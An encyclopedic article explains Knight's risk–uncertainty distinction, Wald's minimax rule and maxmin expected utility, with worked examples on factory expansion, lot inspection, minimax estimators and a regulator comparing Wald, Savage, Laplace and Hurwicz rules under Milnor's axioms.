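# Minimax and maxmin expected utility under Knightian uncertainty, and their use in ruin-averse AI agents

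## Risk, Knightian uncertainty and ruin

Minimax and maxmin expected utility are rules for making decisions when the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after a distinction Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Both rules rank options by how badly each could turn out. Statisticians and economists developed them for people and firms, and AI researchers have since adapted them for programs that plan, learn and act on their own, partly in the hope of building agents that avoid ruin.

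The statistician Abraham Wald's rule is to choose the act with the best worst case. It is called maximin when outcomes are measured as gains and minimax when they are measured as losses. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility (MMEU), which is to choose the act whose lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions is highest.

### Acts, states and expected utility

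Knight gives the example of a manufacturer considering whether to expand his factory. Decision theorists would describe his problem in terms of states, acts and outcomes. A state is a way the world might be, an act is something he can choose to do, and an outcome is the result of an act in a given state.

| Act | Demand grows | Demand stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Large extension, on borrowed money | 100 | 0 (bankruptcy) |
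| Small extension | 70 | 30 |
| No extension | 40 | 40 |

The entries are utilities, numbers for how much he values each outcome. The scale runs from 0 for the worst outcome in the table to 100 for the best. These end points are arbitrary, but they fix the meaning of the values in between. A small extension in a growing market gets 70 because he would be equally content with a lottery that gave him a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst.

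If he also has a probability p(s) for each state s, he can work out the expected utility of an act a by weighting each utility by its probability and adding up:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

Suppose he puts the chance of growth at 0.6. The expected value is then 60 for the large extension, 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 for the small one, and 40 for doing nothing, so he should borrow and build the large extension.

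Now suppose that he has no such figure. Under Wald's rule he compares the worst entries in each row, 0, 30 and 40, and leaves the works alone. To use MMEU he needs a set of priors, each a probability distribution over the states that he holds before seeing further evidence. Perhaps he puts the chance of growth between 0.4 and 0.7. The lowest expected utilities are then 40, 46 and 40, so he builds the small extension. The first two occur when the chance of growth is 0.4, while doing nothing gives 40 at every prior. With a single prior in the set, MMEU is ordinary expected utility. With every possible prior in it, from certain growth to certain stagnation, MMEU gives the same answer as Wald's rule. His decision can therefore depend heavily on how he arrived at 0.4 and 0.7, and MMEU includes no method for setting them.

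### What Knight and Keynes claimed

Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty to explain why firms make profits even though perfect competition should push prices down to costs. He thought the common explanation, that profit rewards people for bearing risk, confused the two. When people know the odds, they can treat the risk as a cost of business, so bearing it yields no profit. A champagne maker, for example, can't predict which bottles will burst, but he loses a fairly constant share of them and can pass that cost on to customers. Fires are too rare for most building owners to average out alone, so they pool the hazard through insurance. Knight concluded that profit must come from uncertainty in a sense "radically distinct from the familiar notion of Risk".

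Knight sorted probability judgements by how well the cases behind them can be grouped. The throws of a perfect die are alike in every respect that matters, so a person can calculate the chance of a six without throwing it. Knight called this *a priori* probability and thought that business almost never meets it. An insurer cannot deduce the chance that a building will burn, but can count fires among roughly similar buildings to get a statistical probability. A manufacturer making a nearly unique decision can do neither, because there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances", and has only an estimate. In the following chapter, Knight reserved the word "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for the estimates.

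Knight drew a less sharp line between risk and uncertainty than later summaries suggest. He allowed that no two buildings are quite alike and that hardly any decision is without some precedent, so statistical probability shades into estimate by degrees. He also insisted that business people attach a probability to their estimates by judging how the venture will go and then how far to trust that judgement. The second step yields a fraction that looks just like a probability, but Knight objected that it has no objective basis. He held that a man who has to bet on an urn, knowing only that it contains red and black balls, must act as though the colours were equally likely, but he did not accept that probability consists in this kind of ignorance.

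John Maynard Keynes made a parallel claim in the same year, and in one respect a stronger one. Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability*, took probability to be a logical relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion, and held that many such relations have no numerical value. The philosopher C. D. Broad, reviewing the book, put the condition for a number this way: the possibilities must divide into exclusive and equally probable alternatives that cover every case, as they do in games of chance and seldom elsewhere. Broad (1922) stressed how far this goes beyond saying that the numbers exist and are hard to find. Keynes's illustration was a walk under black clouds with a high barometer. Rain may then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and it is arbitrary whether one takes the umbrella. (A set of priors is one later way of writing down such a state of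 mind, with some members putting rain above one half and others below.)

Writers often confuse Keynes's 1921 argument, which concerned logic, with a more famous passage he wrote later. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) wrote that our knowledge of the future is "fluctuating, vague and uncertain", and contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war. That passage is about investment and wealth, and why classical economic theory handles them badly.

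### The reply from betting

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1922) objected almost at once that a probability might well have a number even if our logical insight is too poor for us to find it. A few years later he took a different and more influential approach, which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage also developed. They based a person's probabilities on the bets that person would make, instead of looking for a fact that made the numbers correct.

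The manufacturer can choose between two tickets. One pays $100 if demand grows. The other pays $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, and he may count the red ones. With 90 red balls he prefers the urn, with 10 he prefers to bet on demand, and somewhere in between he switches. If he switches at 60, his probability of growth is 0.6, even if he says he doesn't have one. De Finetti added that such probabilities should be consistent because inconsistent ones can lead to a certain loss. Someone who will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if demand grows, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not, spends $1.20 and gets back $1 in either case.

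On this view, almost no uncertainty belongs in Knight's unmeasurable category. The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued against the view in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), but he granted that if a person's bets are orderly enough, much or all of what Knight called unmeasurable "would have succumbed to measurement". He also cited Kenneth Arrow's 1951 remark that Knight's uncertainties behave surprisingly like ordinary probabilities.

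"Orderly enough" is where the assumptions come in. Savage stated them as postulates, and two carry most of the weight. One is that the person can rank any two acts, or is indifferent between them. Keynes's walker, if he takes the barometer and the clouds seriously, may not be able to. The other is the sure-thing principle. If two acts pay the same in some state, then the size of that shared payment should not affect the choice between them. The defence of it is that the person would not prefer the second act if he knew that the state would occur, and would not prefer it if he knew that it would not, so he has no ground for preferring it when he does not know. This is a good argument, and Ellsberg found the postulates plausible in most settings. He nevertheless described choices between bets with known and unknown odds in which many reasonable people violate them and, on reflection, still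 want to. (Howard Raiffa's preferred conclusion, he reports, was that such people need more drill.)

He also pointed out that someone who is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails does not necessarily give each a probability of one half. A person who looks only at the worst outcome, and so uses no probabilities, would also be indifferent, because either bet can leave them with nothing. For the same reason, they would be indifferent between betting on an ace and betting against one.

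Ruin is also a problem for the betting method, which requires prizes to be worth the same in every state. A ticket that pays $100 if its holder dies is worth nothing to him when it pays, so the price he would give for it is weak evidence of how likely he thinks he is to die.

Ramsey seems to have seen how conditional the result was. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* stopped treating subjective probability as a psychological quantity and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility. Read that way, the reply shows that anyone who satisfies the postulates acts as if he had a probability. It does not show that everyone has one, and it gives someone who rejects the sure-thing principle no independent reason to accept it. It also leaves Knight's complaint largely unanswered, because a switch at 60 red balls is good evidence of how the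 manufacturer would bet but very poor evidence of how often extensions like his succeed.

### Two kinds of aversion

Risk aversion is easy to confuse with ambiguity aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a certain amount to a gamble with known odds and the same average payoff, such as a sure $50 over a coin toss for $100. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, for the same prize.

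Expected utility represents risk aversion with a concave utility function. If utility is the square root of the money, the sure $50 has a utility of about 7.1, while the coin toss has an expected utility of half of 10, or 5. Concavity can't explain the preference between the urns, because both bets pay either the full prize or nothing, so changing the utility function affects them equally. An agent can therefore be ambiguity-averse without being risk-averse. MMEU allows for this because the caution in it comes from the set of priors, so utility can be linear in money.

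### Ruin

Ruin is an outcome from which the agent, or those it acts for, cannot recover. Bankruptcy is ruin for a manufacturer if nobody will ever lend to him again, but only a setback if he is trading again in two years. The definition includes those the agent acts for because an agent may survive a disaster that its principals do not. For example, an operator can restart a trading program the morning after it loses a client's savings, but restarting it does not recover the savings.

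How bad an outcome is and whether it can be reversed are separate matters, though people often use "ruin" for any very bad result. Suppose a shop earns 1 a day. If a fire costs it 50, it can earn that back in fifty ordinary days. If the council permanently withdraws its licence at the end of day 10, that day's takings are normal, but the owner loses the 990 the shop would have earned by day 1,000. Planning researchers call a condition with no exit an absorbing state. Here "state" means the agent's situation, whereas in the table it meant a way the world may be. An absorbing state isn't necessarily ruin, since retirement on a full pension is also final.

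Disliking variable outcomes is also different from avoiding ruin, and the two can conflict. An agent that cared only about reducing variability would choose certain bankruptcy over an even chance of bankruptcy or survival.

Wald's rule does not depend on whether the worst case is ruinous. If the 0 in the table were 35, a stalled market would cost the manufacturer money but not bankrupt him. The worst cases would then be 35, 30 and 40, and he would still do nothing, giving up the chance of 100 to avoid a shortfall of 5. The rule kept him from bankruptcy in the original table because bankruptcy happened to be the lowest entry.

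Knight's view of decisions that risk ruin is awkward for anyone who cites him in support of worst-case rules. He wrote that when a single case is all that matters, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. His main reservation was that people rarely face a case in isolation, because errors in one decision tend to cancel against errors in others, but he made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. Together, these remarks suggest that the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters least for conduct when ruin threatens. Knight added that the size of the stakes, and how often similar ones are likely to recur in a lifetime, should affect how a person approaches such a choice, alongside the odds, but he did not say how.

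Knight did not propose minimax or maxmin expected utility. Wald published the first version of minimax in 1939, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of maxmin expected utility appeared in 1989. Knight's remedies for uncertainty are mostly institutional: pooling cases, leaving the hazard to people better placed to bear it, spreading losses across many people, and improving prediction and control. He came closest to a rule of caution when he suggested that industry might move towards lines of work with less uncertainty, but this does not involve comparing worst cases.

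## Wald's statistician: acting on a sample without a prior

Knight's manufacturer had only his own judgement to go on, whereas Abraham Wald's statistician can collect data before deciding. In the main example in Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), an inspector must accept or reject a lot of N manufactured items, an unknown share p of which is defective. He would rather accept the lot if p is below some threshold p₀ and reject it if p is above. Inspecting every item would cost too much, so he has to decide from a random sample.

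Sampling reduces the inspector's uncertainty but does not turn it into Knight's measurable kind. For any given p, he can calculate the probability of each possible sample. But the possible values of p are the states, and he has no prior over them, so he cannot use the sample to calculate the probability that the lot is bad.

### Loss, decision functions and risk

Wald starts by assigning a loss to each wrong decision. The loss from accepting a lot is zero if p is at or below p₀, and c₁(p − p₀) if p is above it. The loss from rejecting is c₂(p₀ − p) if p is below p₀, and zero otherwise. Since the right decision always has zero loss here, the loss is also the shortfall from the best act, which Savage's later minimax regret rule uses. Where such losses are hard to determine, Wald suggests a cruder loss of 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, with a margin on either side of p₀ in which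 neither decision counts as wrong.

The inspector then chooses a decision function, which is a complete plan for the inspection. For every series of results he might see, the plan specifies whether to stop and accept or reject, or to inspect more items and which ones. It can also use a random device such as a coin. In the language of states and acts, the whole plan is the act, because he can choose it before he sees any items.

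Wald evaluates a plan d by its risk function:

r(F, d) = expected loss from the final decision + expected cost of inspection

F is the true probability distribution of the observations, which in the lot example depends only on p. "Risk" here means expected loss and is unrelated to Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. The expectation is over samples, with F held fixed, so calculating it requires no prior.

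Some plans are better than others whatever F is. Suppose an experimenter takes nine measurements from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 to decide whether its mean is below zero. Wald shows that using their average is uniformly better than using their median, meaning that the risk is never higher and is lower for some values of the mean. The experimenter can save money by stopping after four measurements if their average is already far from zero, and this hardly increases the number of wrong decisions.

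Most comparisons are less clear. Peter Hoff's *Minimax estimation* (2013) considers estimators of a proportion that move the sample proportion four fifths of the way towards a fixed guess. Guesses of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 give three estimators, each with low risk when the truth is near its guess. All three are admissible, meaning that no other estimator is uniformly better, so choosing among them requires another criterion.

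With a prior, the inspector could average the risk over F and pick the plan with the lowest average. Wald calls this a Bayes solution. He objected that in many problems one cannot assume that a prior exists, and that where one does exist the experimenter usually does not know it. His alternative is the minimax solution, a plan d* whose highest risk is as low as possible:

max over F of r(F, d*) ≤ max over F of r(F, d), for every plan d

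Wald argues for minimax solutions briefly and cautiously. He writes that when no prior exists, or the experimenter does not know it, a minimax solution "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution of the decision problem". Gilboa and Schmeidler later cited this remark as a precedent for their own rule. Wald also studied minimax solutions because they helped him prove theorems about other plans, a reason he discussed at much greater length.

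### A game against Nature

Wald's 1939 version of minimax covered only single-stage experiments. By his own account, he recognised its connection with John von Neumann's theory of games in Wald (1945), *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins whatever the other loses. Wald treats Nature as the player who chooses F and the experimenter as the player who chooses d. Neither knows the other's choice, and the experimenter loses r(F, d).

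A small version of the lot problem shows how the game works. Suppose that a lot is either good, with 10 per cent of its items defective, or bad, with 40 per cent. Accepting a bad lot or rejecting a good one costs 10. The inspector can look at one item at negligible cost.

| Plan | Risk if the lot is good | Risk if the lot is bad | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept without looking | 0 | 10 | 10 |
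| Reject without looking | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reject if the item is defective, otherwise accept | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Reject if the item is defective, and one time in three if it is sound | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the third plan, the inspector accepts a bad lot 60 per cent of the time, because that is how often it yields a sound item. He can accept fewer bad lots by sometimes rejecting after a sound item, but he then rejects more good lots too. If he rejects after a sound item one time in three, he rejects 40 per cent of good lots and accepts 40 per cent of bad ones. His risk is then 4 either way, and no plan has a lower maximum risk.

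To see why, suppose that a lot is good with probability 0.4 and bad with probability 0.6. Always rejecting then has an average risk of 0.4 × 10 = 4. The third plan's average risk is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6, which is also 4, and no plan does better. Since a plan's highest risk cannot be below its average, every plan has a highest risk of at least 4. Wald calls this kind of prior least favourable, because the lowest average risk the experimenter can achieve is higher under it than under any other prior. The minimax plan is a Bayes solution for this prior, so an inspector who follows the plan without adopting a prior behaves like one who believes that 60 per cent of lots are bad.

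If 90 per cent of the supplier's lots are good, accepting every lot without inspection gives an average loss of 1, while the minimax plan still gives an average loss of 4. The inspector loses an extra 3 on average by guarding against a worse supplier than the one he has.

Wald conceded that one can hardly claim that Nature wishes to maximise the experimenter's risk, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did, since the experimenter does not know what Nature has chosen. This is a weak argument, because not knowing how something was chosen is no evidence that it was chosen to do harm. Treating Nature as an opponent makes sense when a supplier knows the inspection plan and saves money by shipping bad lots, but much less sense when the defects come from a worn bearing on the production line.

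### Complete classes

The game was also useful to Wald as mathematics, whether or not Nature is really an opponent. A class of plans is complete if, for every plan outside it, some plan inside it is uniformly better. Someone who cares only about risk functions can then ignore everything outside the class. Wald credited the concept to Erich Lehmann, who had found such a class for one special kind of test. Wald himself proved that under quite general conditions the Bayes solutions form a complete class.

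The proof uses minimax to show that for any plan d₀ that has bounded risk and is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution is never worse and sometimes better. For each F, subtracting the risk of d₀ from the loss gives an adjusted problem in which d₀ has zero risk everywhere. Let d₁ be a minimax solution of the adjusted problem. Its highest adjusted risk can't be above zero, because d₀ already achieves zero, so d₁ is never worse than d₀ in the original problem. Since d₁ is a Bayes solution and d₀ is not, their risks must differ for some F, and d₁ is better there.

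How literally one can take "Bayes solution" depends on Wald's conditions. He assumes that losses are bounded and that the cost of inspection grows without limit as observations accumulate, along with technical conditions on the distributions and plans. These assumptions guarantee that a minimax solution exists and is at least a limit of Bayes solutions. To guarantee a least favourable prior, he also requires the loss to vary smoothly with F and the set of possible distributions to be compact, which roughly means that the set includes its boundary and does not extend forever.

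Normal distributions with a known variance and an unrestricted mean fail that test. The sample average is a minimax estimate of the mean, with the same risk wherever the mean lies, but Hoff points out that no prior makes it a Bayes solution. Bayes solutions only approach it as their normal priors become more spread out. Wald (1949) used this family in *Statistical Decision Functions*, an article with the same title as the later book, to show why he wanted to weaken the compactness condition. He proved that minimax solutions exist without that condition for most of the problems in the statistical literature.

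These theorems show that a statistician without a prior who avoids plans that are uniformly worse than others will still choose a plan that some prior would have justified, or a limit of such plans. But they give him no reason to believe that prior, and they don't help him choose among the Bayes solutions that are not uniformly worse than another.

### Estimating a proportion

The inspector may want to estimate p instead of accepting or rejecting the lot. Suppose he finds X defective items in a sample of n from a very large lot, and his loss is the square of his error. The obvious estimate is the sample proportion X/n, whose risk is p(1 − p)/n. This risk is highest at p = 1/2, and another estimate has a lower maximum risk.

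Hoff finds the minimax estimator by looking for a Bayes solution with constant risk. He starts from a beta prior, a standard family of distributions for a proportion, with two parameters a and b. The Bayes estimate is (X + a)/(n + a + b), as if the inspector had already seen a defective items and b sound ones. Its risk is the variance plus the square of the bias:

r(p) = [n p(1 − p) + (a − p(a + b))²] / (n + a + b)²

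The terms in p² cancel if (a + b)² = n, and the terms in p cancel if 2a(a + b) = n. Both hold when a = b = √n/2. The estimator is then

(X + √n/2) / (n + √n)

and its risk is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) for every p.

A Bayes estimator with constant risk is minimax. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Stat 710 Lecture 3* (2019) proves this in one line. Any other estimator's highest risk is at least its average risk under the prior, which is at least the Bayes estimator's average risk. Because the Bayes estimator's risk is constant, its average risk equals its highest risk.

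The inspector doesn't need to toss a coin this time, because squared error is a convex loss. Hodges and Lehmann (1950) showed in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* that randomising cannot help with such losses. Instead of tossing a coin between estimates of 0.2 and 0.4, he could report 0.3 and have a lower squared error on average. He had no such option with the lot, because he could not partly accept it.

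With n = 100, the minimax estimator is (X + 5)/110. Its risk compares with that of the sample proportion as follows.

| True share p | Risk of X/100 | Risk of (X + 5)/110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 |
| 0.3 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 |
| 0.1 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 |

The two risks are equal where p(1 − p) = 100/484, which happens when p is about 0.29 or 0.71. Between those values the minimax estimator has the lower risk, by at most 17 per cent. Anywhere else the sample proportion is better. When 10 per cent of items are defective, the minimax estimator has more than twice the risk of the sample proportion, and at 1 per cent it has about 21 times the risk. An inspector who finds one defective item in 100 and uses the minimax estimator would report a share of 6/110, or 5.5 per cent.

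As the sample grows, the minimax estimator has lower risk than the sample proportion over a narrower range of p, and its advantage shrinks. At n = 10,000 its risk is lower only if p is within about 0.07 of one half, and then by at most 2 per cent.

The least favourable prior puts most of its weight on the values of p that are hardest to estimate under this loss function, which are the values the inspector is guarding against. It contains no information about the lot. For n = 100 it is the beta distribution with a = b = 5, which gives p a 96 per cent chance of being between 0.2 and 0.8, and less than one chance in a thousand of being below 0.1. That would be an absurd opinion about a factory that normally turns out a few bad items in a hundred. The prior also concentrates more tightly around one half as n grows, whereas an honest opinion about the factory should not depend on how many items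 someone plans to inspect.

Which estimator is minimax depends on the loss. Hoff divides the squared error by p(1 − p), so that a given error counts about 25 times as much at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.5. The sample proportion then has a constant risk of 1/n and is minimax. An inspector who cares about proportionate errors in small defect rates would want a loss closer to this one. If he used plain squared error, the minimax rule would protect him against large absolute errors instead.

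The statistician can also narrow the set of possible distributions, which Wald treats as part of the statement of the problem. If he is sure that no lot is more than 20 per cent defective, he can exclude higher defect rates and look for the estimator with the lowest maximum risk over the rest. This helps only as far as the 20 per cent limit is well founded.

The case for minimax is stronger than the proportion example suggests. Hoff describes an estimator, named after Joseph Hodges, for the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. For a sample of size n, it equals the sample average unless that average is within 1/n^(1/4) of zero, in which case the estimate is zero. For any fixed mean, it looks at least as good as the sample average once the sample is large enough, and much better if the mean is zero. But its risk is high for means close to but not equal to zero. With 100 observations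 and a true mean of 0.2, its risk is at least three and a half times that of the sample average. The means where it does badly get closer to zero as n grows, so checking one fixed mean at a time misses the problem. Comparing the two estimators' maximum risks reveals it, because the ratio between them grows without limit.

### When minimax gives no guidance

In some problems every plan has the same highest risk. Suppose the inspector wants to estimate the mean of a normal distribution and knows neither the mean nor the variance. Because the variance can be arbitrarily large, every estimator's highest risk is infinite. As Hoff notes, every estimator is then trivially minimax. The minimax criterion therefore ranks always answering 7 equal to taking the sample average.

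In other problems, following the rule can mean ignoring the data. Suppose that in the lot example any wrong decision carries a loss of 1, with no margin around p₀. If the lot is so large that p can be arbitrarily close to p₀, samples from a lot just above the threshold look almost the same as samples from a lot just below it, so the inspector will reject the two almost equally often whatever he does. His chances of error on the two lots therefore add up to almost 1, and his highest risk cannot be below 1/2. He can achieve 1/2 by tossing a coin without inspecting anything. If inspection is free, many sensible tests also achieve 1/2, and the rule ranks them equally with the coin toss. If inspection costs anything, the rule ranks the coin toss above them.

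This kind of failure is common when each type of error carries a fixed loss, no matter how close the truth is to the boundary. There are usually many minimax procedures, and when there is only one, it tends to be useless. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Minimax statistical procedure* warns that the minimax principle does not always lead to a reasonable conclusion. It gives an example of two procedures in which the one with the higher maximum risk is the better choice.

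Statisticians have several replies, most of which involve stating the problem better. One is to use Wald's margin around p₀. Suppose either decision counts as correct for lots with between 5 and 15 per cent defective. An inspector who samples 100 items and rejects the lot on finding ten or more defective will then err less than 6 per cent of the time on any other lot, whereas tossing a coin still gives the wrong decision half the time. Wald's proportional losses also work, because a mistake near the threshold then causes almost no loss. For the normal mean, Hoff suggests either putting an upper limit on the variance or, preferably, dividing the squared error by the variance. Either change makes the sample average non-trivially minimax, and the value of the limit does not matter.

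A different reply, proposed by Lehmann, adds a second requirement that a procedure be unbiased, meaning that its decisions, as measured by the loss, should on average fit the true state at least as well as they fit any other. For the lot with fixed losses and free inspection, the unbiased procedures are exactly the minimax ones, including the coin. But within this class the inspector can look for the test that does best in every state, which brings him back to ordinary hypothesis testing. The requirement is less helpful in some problems with more than two decisions, where only poor procedures meet it, or none do.

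Even a sensible minimax procedure can be uniformly worse than another. A unique minimax procedure must be admissible, but one of several may not be. Hoff gives the example of estimating three or more normal means together, where the separate sample averages are minimax but other estimators are never worse and sometimes better.

### Rare disasters

Suppose now that accepting a bad lot is ruinous, perhaps because the items are brake parts. A good lot still has 10 per cent defective items and a bad lot 40 per cent, and rejecting a good lot still costs 10, but accepting a bad one now costs 1,000 instead of 10.

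The minimax inspector becomes far more cautious. He rejects the lot whenever the item he inspects is defective, and accepts it only about 1.6 per cent of the time when the item is sound. His risk is about 9.85 whether the lot is good or bad. He still accepts almost one bad lot in a hundred, because Wald's rule limits the worst expected loss, and a one per cent chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of only 10. Rejecting every lot would rule out the disaster, but it isn't minimax because its highest risk is 10. Raising the loss further would lower the chance of disaster he accepts, but never to zero. Only an infinite loss would do that, and Wald's theorems assume that losses are bounded.

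Wald did discuss errors that one might not want to trade against each other in this way. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's existing theory of hypothesis testing limited the probability of one type of error before dealing with the other. Wald thought such limits might be desirable when one error could cost lives and the other only money. His theory allows for them, because the experimenter can exclude plans that exceed the limit and then look for a minimax solution among the rest.

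If the inspector insists on accepting no more than one bad lot in a thousand, his highest risk rises from about 9.85 to 9.985. The increase is small only because he was already rejecting nearly every lot. He also has to choose the one-in-a-thousand limit himself, since minimax does not determine it.

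## A possible catastrophe without probabilities: four rules compared

Unlike Wald's inspector, who could take a sample, a regulator who must decide about a new technology before anyone has used it may have no data. Suppose she can allow the technology, allow it with limits, or forbid it. Suppose also that it will turn out to be either benign or harmful, and that she has no probability for either outcome.

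| Act | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | −1,000 |
| Allow with limits | 60 | −10 |
| Forbid | 0 | 0 |

The utilities are those of the public she acts for. Zero represents life without the technology, and −1,000 represents ruin, which might mean a great many deaths. Limits might mean a licence for a few supervised sites, where an accident would stay small.

### One table, four rules

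Under Wald's rule she compares the worst outcomes, −1,000, −10 and 0, and forbids the technology.

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, and Sinn (1980) also credits Jürg Niehans, who published it in 1948. Regret is the shortfall from the best act in the same state. If the technology is benign, she should have allowed it, so limits cost her 40 and forbidding costs her 100. If it is harmful, she should have forbidden it, so allowing it costs her 1,000 and limits cost her 10. The largest regrets are 1,000, 40 and 100, and she chooses limits. (AI researchers later used regret to select training environments for agents.)

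Laplace's rule, also called the principle of insufficient reason, is to treat the states as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one, and then maximise expected utility. The expected utilities are −450, 25 and 0, so she again chooses limits.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz, also in 1951, suggested looking at the best outcome as well as the worst. The regulator picks an optimism weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each act as follows:

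score = α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

| Act | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Average | Hurwicz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | −1,000 | 1,000 | −450 | 1,100α − 1,000 |
| Allow with limits | −10 | 40 | 25 | 70α − 10 |
| Forbid | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Limits have the highest score if α is between 1/7 and about 0.96. Below that range she forbids the technology, and above it she allows it freely. When α is 0, Hurwicz's rule is the same as Wald's.

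No act in this table does better in the harmful state than in the benign one, so α works just like a probability that the technology is benign. A regulator who maximised expected utility would therefore choose limits if she put the chance of harm between about 4 and 86 per cent. Under Wald's rule, she acts as if the chance of harm were at least 86 per cent.

If she may randomise, as Wald's inspector could, minimax regret can favour an unwelcome lottery. Allowing the technology freely with a probability of 3 per cent, and imposing limits otherwise, lowers her largest expected regret from 40 to 39.7. The rule therefore favours exposing the public to a chance of ruin in order to forgo slightly less if the technology is benign.

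### When every act can end in ruin

Now suppose that another country might release a dangerous version of the technology, and nothing the regulator does at home would affect the damage.

| Act | Benign | Harmful | Disaster from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Allow with limits | 60 | −10 | −1,000 |
| Forbid | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

Every act now has a worst outcome of −1,000, so Wald's rule ranks all three equally. Under this rule, she no longer has a reason not to allow the technology freely, even though doing so adds a second possible cause of ruin that the other acts avoid.

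Hurwicz's rule does worse. The acts' worst outcomes are equal, so only their best outcomes can distinguish them, and she allows the technology freely for any α above 0. Under the other two rules she still chooses limits. Every act has zero regret in a state where all acts do equally badly, and the averages, now about −633, −317 and −333, have changed but kept their order.

The tie also extends to plainly foolish acts. If she forbade the technology and also closed some harmless laboratories, the payoffs would be −50, −50 and −1,000, and Wald's rule would rank this equal to forbidding the technology alone. Small differences in the hopeless state can also decide the ranking. If experience with a limited version would make the foreign disaster very slightly less bad, −999 instead of −1,000, Wald's rule would favour limits for that reason alone.

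An obvious fix is leximin, short for lexicographic maximin. It compares the worst outcomes first, then the second-worst if those are equal, and so on. The second-worst outcomes here are −1,000 for allowing, −10 for limits and 0 for forbidding, so she again forbids the technology. Leximin also ranks closing the harmless laboratories below a simple ban. But it helps only with exact ties. If limits give −999 in the foreign disaster, leximin favours limits, as Wald's rule does. It does so however small the advantage, and switches back to forbidding only when the advantage is exactly zero.

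### Milnor's axioms

The mathematician John Milnor, in *Games Against Nature* (1951), studied such rules by asking which general requirements each one meets. All four rules meet several of them. They rank every pair of acts consistently, ignore how the acts and states are labelled, prefer an act that is better in every state, don't jump when utilities change slightly, and don't depend on the scale used for utility. They differ on four others:

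- **Row adjunction.** Adding an act should not change the ranking of the acts already there. Minimax regret breaks this. Suppose an adviser proposes a programme of defences that would give −150 if the technology is benign and 200 if it is harmful. The largest regrets become 1,200 for allowing, 210 for limits, 200 for forbidding and 250 for the programme. The regulator rejects the programme, but she now forbids the technology instead of limiting it.
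- **Column linearity.** Adding the same amount to every act's utility in one state should not change the ranking. Wald's and Hurwicz's rules break this. Suppose a fund will pay the public the equivalent of 1,000 if the technology is harmful, whatever the regulator does. The worst outcomes are then 0, 60 and 0, and a follower of Wald switches from forbidding to limits. A follower of Hurwicz with α at 0.9 switches from limits to forbidding.
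- **Column duplication.** Splitting a state into two in which every act does as before should not change the ranking. Laplace's rule breaks this. If she divides "harmful" into seven kinds of harm and leaves "benign" whole, she forbids the technology. If she divides "benign" into 25 kinds and leaves "harmful" whole, she allows it freely.
- **Convexity.** Tossing a coin between two equally good acts should be no worse than choosing either. Hurwicz's rule breaks this. With α at 0.5, an act that pays 100 in only one of three states, and otherwise nothing, scores 50. So does an act that pays 100 only in another state. A coin toss between them is worth 50 in each of those two states and scores 25.

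Wald's rule breaks only column linearity, which is reasonable to defend because the payment from the fund changes which state is worst for the regulator, giving someone who cares about the worst case a reason to reconsider. Laplace's failure on duplication is harder to excuse, because there is seldom a natural way to count the possible futures of a new technology. However, TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010) favours Laplace's rule, treating row adjunction as particularly important for its field and duplication as not important at all.

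No rule can satisfy all of Milnor's axioms. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) restates the result that a rule must be Laplace's if it ranks acts consistently, ignores labels, respects domination and satisfies row adjunction and column linearity. But Laplace's rule breaks another of the axioms, column duplication. An example shows where Laplace's equal weights come from. Suppose limits give 60 in the benign state and −10 in the other, while a second act gives 25 in both. Under column linearity, subtracting 35 from both acts in the benign state doesn't change their ranking. Limits then give 25 and −10, and the second act gives −10 and 25. The acts now differ only in the labels of the states, so they must be equally good. Limits are therefore worth 25, the average of their two utilities, as they are under Laplace's rule.

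Giving up column linearity, the least intuitive of the axioms, isn't enough to solve the problem if the rule must also prefer an act that is better in one state and no worse in any other. Gustafsson (2022) proves this with three acts in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
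| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A and B each give the same payoff in states 2 and 3, so column duplication lets us merge those states. A then gives 2 and 1 and B gives 1 and 2, so they differ only in their state labels and are equally good. B and C are also equally good, since swapping states 1 and 3 turns one into the other. So A and C are equally good, although C is better in state 2 and the same elsewhere.

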